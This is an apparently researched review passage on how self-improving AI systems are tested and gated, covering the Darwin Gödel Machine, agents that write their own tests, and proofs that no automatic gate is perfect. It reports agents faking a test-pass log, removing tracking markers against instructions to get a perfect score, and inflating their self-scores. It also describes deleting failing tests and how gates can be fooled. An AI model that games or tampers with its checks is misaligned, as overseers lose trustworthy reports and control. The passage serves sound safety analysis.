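*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates selection with an imperfect test. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has an alignment score, which the test measures, and a true value, which it does not. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its score is positive but its value is negative. Models with higher average alignment scores leave more descendants.

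When score and value were uncorrelated, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from about 25% at the start to 34.7% at the end. When they were perfectly correlated, no beliefs were deceptive. In runs with mutation and a mixed population of beliefs, increasing selection strength from its lowest to its highest setting raised the final test score but lowered the average true value from −0.058 to −0.083.

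Eicher also reports that when only 10% of beliefs came from a deceptive group, 31.8% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Comparing these figures exaggerates the effect of selection, because more than 10% of the beliefs were deceptive at the start. Some beliefs from a neutral group, whose average value was just above zero, had a positive score and a negative value, so they also counted as deceptive.

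The simulation then compared several defences with an unchanging test. Adaptive tests that targeted common deceptive beliefs lowered average true value by 0.060 when used alone. Evaluators whose scores became more closely correlated with true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but the models' test scores also fell. Combining both defences with mutation reduced the share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, with no clear change in test scores.

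Eicher attributes this result to the three changes working together. Mutation may supply better beliefs, which a more accurate test can then favour. But the simulation did not test the changes in pairs, so better evaluators and mutation might have produced most of the improvement without adaptive tests. The simulation also assumed that the evaluators would improve. Developers would have to improve theirs by finding out which high-scoring systems are actually useful.

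## Deciding which self-modifications to accept

Developers can use a gate to control which changes a self-improving system makes to itself, whereas in Harris's population model the programs decide. The system proposes a change, the gate accepts or rejects it, and the resulting version proposes the next one. Accepting a bad change can have lasting effects, because the altered system designs later changes and may be able to alter the gate.

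### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Nobody can find such proofs for most changes to a real coding agent. For example, a tool for running tests sounds useful, but it may confuse an agent working in a setup the tool wasn't designed for.

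*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark. The system starts with one agent, made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 iterations, the software picks an agent from an archive. The agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The harness then tests the new agent on programming tasks. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

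A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Agents with high scores and few offspring are then more likely to become parents. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that required each agent to match its parent's score would have rejected them. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This resembles Harris's lineage exponent.

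The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. It did worse without the archive or when the original agent made all the modifications. Selecting agents on a benchmark can inflate their scores on it, and SWE-bench Verified accepts some wrong patches. But the new features also helped with other language models, and an agent selected only on Python tasks improved in Rust, C++ and Go. Exploits of particular tests would be unlikely to transfer so widely. The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted *Darwin Gödel Machine* in 2026 after peer review.

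Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that faked a log showing that its unit tests had passed, when it had never run them. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its code change as tested. Sakana AI calls this reward hacking, but the harness ran its own tests, so a fake log could mislead the agent without directly raising its benchmark score.

The developers then asked the system to fix the problem. They added markers to record real tool use, and rewarded agents for a low rate of invented tool use. Many agents found genuine solutions. Others removed the markers, which their instructions prohibited, and one got a perfect score by doing so. This was tampering, because the score depended on markers in code that the agents could edit. The developers noticed because the archive, which the agents could not control, recorded every change. *Hyper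 Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that some other systems, including Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, also let agents edit the procedure that modifies them. In such systems, developers have to protect the gate and its records separately.

### Agents that write their own tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark came from outside the system. A developer who has no suitable benchmark for an open-ended task may let the agent write its own tests instead. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, measured how well this works on Atari video games.

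Each agent kept one file with a program that played the game and another with tests of that program. The agent could rewrite both files in each of ten rounds. The tests produced a self-score between 0 and 1. The team also measured the program's real score in games the agent could not see, and never showed the agent that score.

Seven models played five games, for a total of 35 combinations. Every final self-score was at least 0.70, but 15 of the 35 final programs scored lower than random play. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score in every game:

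| Game | Random play | Human player | GPT-5.5, hidden score | GPT-5.5, self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 1.00 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 | 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 271.8 | 1.00 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 879.0 | 1.00 |

An agent could produce this gap without cheating, by building the same mistaken assumption into both files. The hidden games also differed from the ones the agent knew, for instance by sometimes repeating the previous action, so some of the gap reflects conditions the agent could not have known about.

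In some runs, the agent never found a good strategy, and in others it found one but later overwrote it while its tests continued to pass. Guo and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to destroy strategies they have already found, while stronger models are more stable but misjudge how their programs will perform in the hidden games. Their figures give only limited support for this difference. In a smaller Breakout experiment, GPT-5.5 lost 9.5 points from an average peak of 17.0, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 5.8 from a peak of 18.0. The experiments do show that the gap persists in strong models.

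### What an outside audit changed

Guo and colleagues then added an external gate called SEAL. The harness plays a set of hidden games with both the current program and the proposed one. These games are separate from the ones that produce the final score. If the current program scores b and the proposed one scores c, the gate accepts the change when

c ≥ b − max(d, ρ|b|)

where d and ρ set how much of a decline the gate tolerates. After a rejection, the harness restores both the old program and the old tests. The agent learns only whether the gate accepted its change.

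The table shows average final scores in Breakout over three runs:

| Model | No gate | Tests may only get stricter | Gate based on the agent's own tests | Hidden audit | Hidden audit, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
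| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | Timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

The hidden audit improved every model's average. Requiring stricter tests lowered four of the six averages, perhaps because an agent can make tests harder without making them more like the real game. Revealing the audit's scores never helped. The largest difference, for Doubao, is uncertain because its results varied widely between runs.

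These conditions did not all allow the same number of proposals, so the team ran a smaller comparison with equal numbers on four models. The average final score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with a gate based on the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with the hidden audit. The agent's own tests, combined with the ability to reject changes and restore the previous version, therefore produced about four-fifths of the audit's improvement without any outside evidence. Both gates almost eliminated the loss of strategies that the agents had already found. These results weaken the paper's conclusion that an external signal is necessary, although the audit did better than the agent's own tests on three of the four models.

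The audit also helped in three other games. In 12 comparisons, it raised the final score in nine, made no difference in two and slightly lowered it in one. But in one Breakout run, the gate accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

Small losses can add up too, because the gate compares each proposal with the current version instead of the best earlier one. If it tolerates a 10% decline per change, ten successive changes could leave only about 35% of the original score. Also comparing each proposal with the best earlier version would prevent this.

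Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on gates that use only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the probability of rejecting a harmless change and β the probability of accepting a harmful one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

where TV measures how differently harmless and harmful changes appear in that evidence, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, so one of them must be at least 40%. An outside audit helps only if it provides evidence that separates the two kinds of change better.

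### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts every improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, proves that no program that always finishes can be both if it has to judge every possible change, even with unlimited access to the code being changed.

The proof needs only a simple definition of improvement. Suppose that a program is good if it outputs 1 and bad otherwise. Let p be the current program, which outputs 0, and let V be a supposedly perfect gate. Now write a candidate program q that runs V on the proposal to replace p with q, and then defies the verdict:

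- If V accepts q, q outputs 0.
- If V rejects q, q outputs 1.

If V accepts q, it has accepted a program no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, it has rejected an improvement, so V is not complete. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that q can refer to its own code in this way.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can decide any nontrivial question about what arbitrary programs do. They also show that no program acting as the gate can reliably find a single improvement in every list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. The generator can include a candidate built to make the search fail.

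Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change. A gate that requires a proof, like the Gödel machine's, is more useful, and it is sound if its proof system is sound. But it must reject infinitely many real improvements. To show that q is better than p, the gate has to prove that p never outputs 1, and some programs run forever even though no proof of this exists. Chlipala's verified compiler makes a similar trade-off, since its gate accepts only programs that it can prove equivalent to the original.

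The theorem also rules out a random gate that always finishes and is right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal. Another program could simulate all the gate's possible coin flips and calculate the more likely verdict, which would make that program a perfect deterministic gate, and no such gate can exist. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to construct a candidate like q, but such a candidate still exists, and the proposer can learn about the gate from its verdicts. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, but the person may make mistakes.

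These results concern the worst case and do not rule out useful gates. The theorem no longer applies if the gate judges only what a program does within a fixed time and considers a fixed number of proposals. The gate can then run every candidate to the time limit. A candidate programmed to run the gate inside itself and do the opposite of what the gate predicts would run out of time first.

But a time limit can hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose an agent answers all ten questions on a test correctly but too slowly, so its timed score is 0. Each update makes one answer fast enough to count and makes another answer wrong. After five updates, the agent gives five fast correct answers and five wrong ones. Its timed score has risen from 0 to 5, while its score without a time limit has fallen from 10 to 5. By its own standard, the gate was correct to accept every update, because each one raised the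 timed score. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

### Keeping total risk finite

A gate that is very reliable on each change may still be unsafe over a long run. If it has a 0.1% chance of admitting an unsafe change at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of admitting at least one over 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

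Over 5,000 steps it is more than 99%. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, an unreviewed preprint, proposes two conditions for a system that improves itself indefinitely:

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … < ∞

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … = ∞

Here δₙ is the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and TPRₙ is the probability that it accepts a safe one. The first condition keeps the total risk finite, which leaves some chance that the system never accepts an unsafe change. The second prevents the gate from achieving this by eventually rejecting almost everything.

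The gate could meet the first condition by becoming stricter over time. If δₙ is 0.1% divided by n², the total over an endless run is only about 0.16%. But by step 1,000, the gate can accept at most one in a billion unsafe changes. A finite total can also be large. If the risks add up to 3 over the whole run and every proposal is unsafe, the chance of never accepting one is only about 5%. The second condition is weak too. Scrivens describes the accepted changes as beneficial, but the formula counts any safe change, including one that improves nothing.

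Scrivens argues that a classifier, which judges changes by measured features, generally cannot meet both conditions if safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features. In one example, the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. A threshold that admits 0.1% of unsafe changes accepts only 1.8% of safe ones. Over 1,000 steps, such a gate would accept about 18 changes if all the proposals were safe, and would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one unsafe change if all were unsafe.

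Lengthening the run helps little. To keep the same total risk over a million steps, the threshold must be strict enough that only one unsafe change in a million passes, and about 87 of a million safe changes would then pass. That is less than five times as many accepted changes from a run 1,000 times as long.

The impossibility result covers only cases where the risk falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p greater than 1. Scrivens notes that a classifier may meet both conditions if the risk falls more slowly while its total stays finite. The result also assumes that changes to the system are continuous, like small adjustments to a model's weights, so it does not directly apply to agents like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which make discrete edits to code.

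### Proving that a small region is safe

Scrivens proposes an escape based on distance. Suppose a robot's controller never brings it closer than a distance m to an obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios. Suppose too that moving the controller's parameters by a distance x changes the robot's path by at most L times x. Any controller within a distance

r = m / L

of the original is then safe in those scenarios, because its path cannot shift far enough to reach an obstacle. The gate accepts every change within this region and never has to run the controller.

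The argument is sound if the original controller is safe, L is large enough, and the scenarios cover the situations that matter. It proves that a change is safe but does not show whether it is useful. A rule that accepts parameters within a given distance is itself a simple classifier, so the method does not show that verification can do something classification inherently cannot. The impossibility result does not apply to this rule because the accepted region contains no unsafe controllers, so safe and unsafe changes do not overlap there.

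In another unreviewed preprint, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested the method on a simulated robot controller with 240 parameters. The distance-based gate accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe. All 18 classifiers accepted unsafe changes, but they faced changes at least 30 times as large. When Scrivens tested the gate on changes of that size, it accepted none.

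A system confined to one small region can keep accepting changes forever without going far, so Scrivens also tested chaining, in which the system moves to a new controller, checks its safety directly and draws a new region around it. This raised performance by about 10% on the original task. In a version with obstacles around a simulated arm, however, the safety margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten regions in a representative run, and progress nearly stopped. One of five runs also accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. The regions in these runs relied on estimates of L, which can be too low. For controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens also calculated bounds on L mathematically, but these made the regions much smaller.

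The language-model test fine-tuned about 1.3 million parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 200 steps. The gate accepted a step without testing it if the model stayed within the region around the last checked version. Otherwise, a safety test with ten prompts decided. Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts:

| Measure | 10-prompt test | 50-prompt test |
|---|---|---|
| Steps accepted without testing | 158 | 151 |
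| Steps tested | 42 | 49 |
| Tested steps rejected | 0 | 20 |
| Final model passed the safety test | Yes | No |

The experiment showed that checking distance can avoid many safety tests. It did not show that the steps accepted without testing were safe, because the safety test covered only the other steps. The lack of rejections in the ten-prompt run is also weak evidence of safety, since 20 of the 49 steps tested with 50 prompts failed.

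The final failure is more serious because the final model would have passed if the gate had restored a safe version after each rejection and the region had been valid. Either training continued from a rejected version or the gate accepted an unsafe change. The region may have been too large. Scrivens calculated its radius with a safety margin of 1.0, but a final score of 0.98 counted as unsafe in the 50-prompt run. If those numbers use the same scale, the model had much less room for error than the calculation assumed. Scrivens acknowledges that the estimate of L is unproven at this scale and that the prompts test the mechanism, not whether the model is safe to release.

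### Finding more answers and allowing more answers

A benchmark score can rise because the system finds acceptable answers more often, or because the gate now accepts answers it used to reject. Lu (2026) separates these two causes with a small program-repair task in the unreviewed preprint *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*. Each program combines eight binary inputs using a tree of seven operators, each of which is AND, OR or XOR. All seven start as AND, and the agent has to change them until the program gives the required output for every combination of inputs.

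| Operators the agent may change | Tasks it can solve | Average checks, trying programs in order | Average checks, using counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four at the bottom | 81 | 41 | 5.56 |
| All seven | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.42 |

When the verifier rejects a program, it returns an input on which the program was wrong. An agent that uses these counterexamples can skip other programs that would fail on the same input. With all seven operators available, this cuts the average number of verifier checks from 1,094 to about 10, but the agent can still solve only the same 2,187 tasks. Total computation falls by less, because the agent has to test the programs it skips against the stored counterexamples.

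Permission to change more operators makes new tasks solvable. For example, a task might require the program to output 1 if the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. When the first four are 1 and the last four are 0, the correct output is 1. But AND, OR and XOR all turn two zeros into zero, so the second half of the program gives 0. Under the old permissions, the top operator is always AND, so the whole program gives 0 as well. No search strategy can solve this task until the permissions change.

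The Darwin Gödel Machine's later agents scored higher because they became better at finding patches that the benchmark's harness would always have accepted. The first agent could already edit any file, and the benchmark's rules stayed the same.

Lu assumes that the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. Without that assumption, a system can also widen what its verifier accepts by weakening the verifier. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tests and then deletes 30 of the tests it fails. Its pass rate rises from 60% to 86%, even though its program has not changed. Running the old and new versions of the agent on both sets of tests would show that the agent had not improved, because both versions would get the same results on each set.

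Some changes to a verifier are harmless. For example, taking the majority verdict from several independent runs makes a randomised verifier more consistent without changing which answers it tends to accept. But repeated calls to one model judge may not be independent, because the judge can make the same mistake each time.

Even a sound verifier does not establish that a new version will work better in real use. Lu recommends choosing successors with new test cases, running the old and new versions on the same cases, and requiring a gain large enough to allow for differences between the tests and real use. The developer also has to limit the chance of wrongly accepting any successor across the whole run, since a system that proposes enough successors will eventually produce one that scores well by luck.
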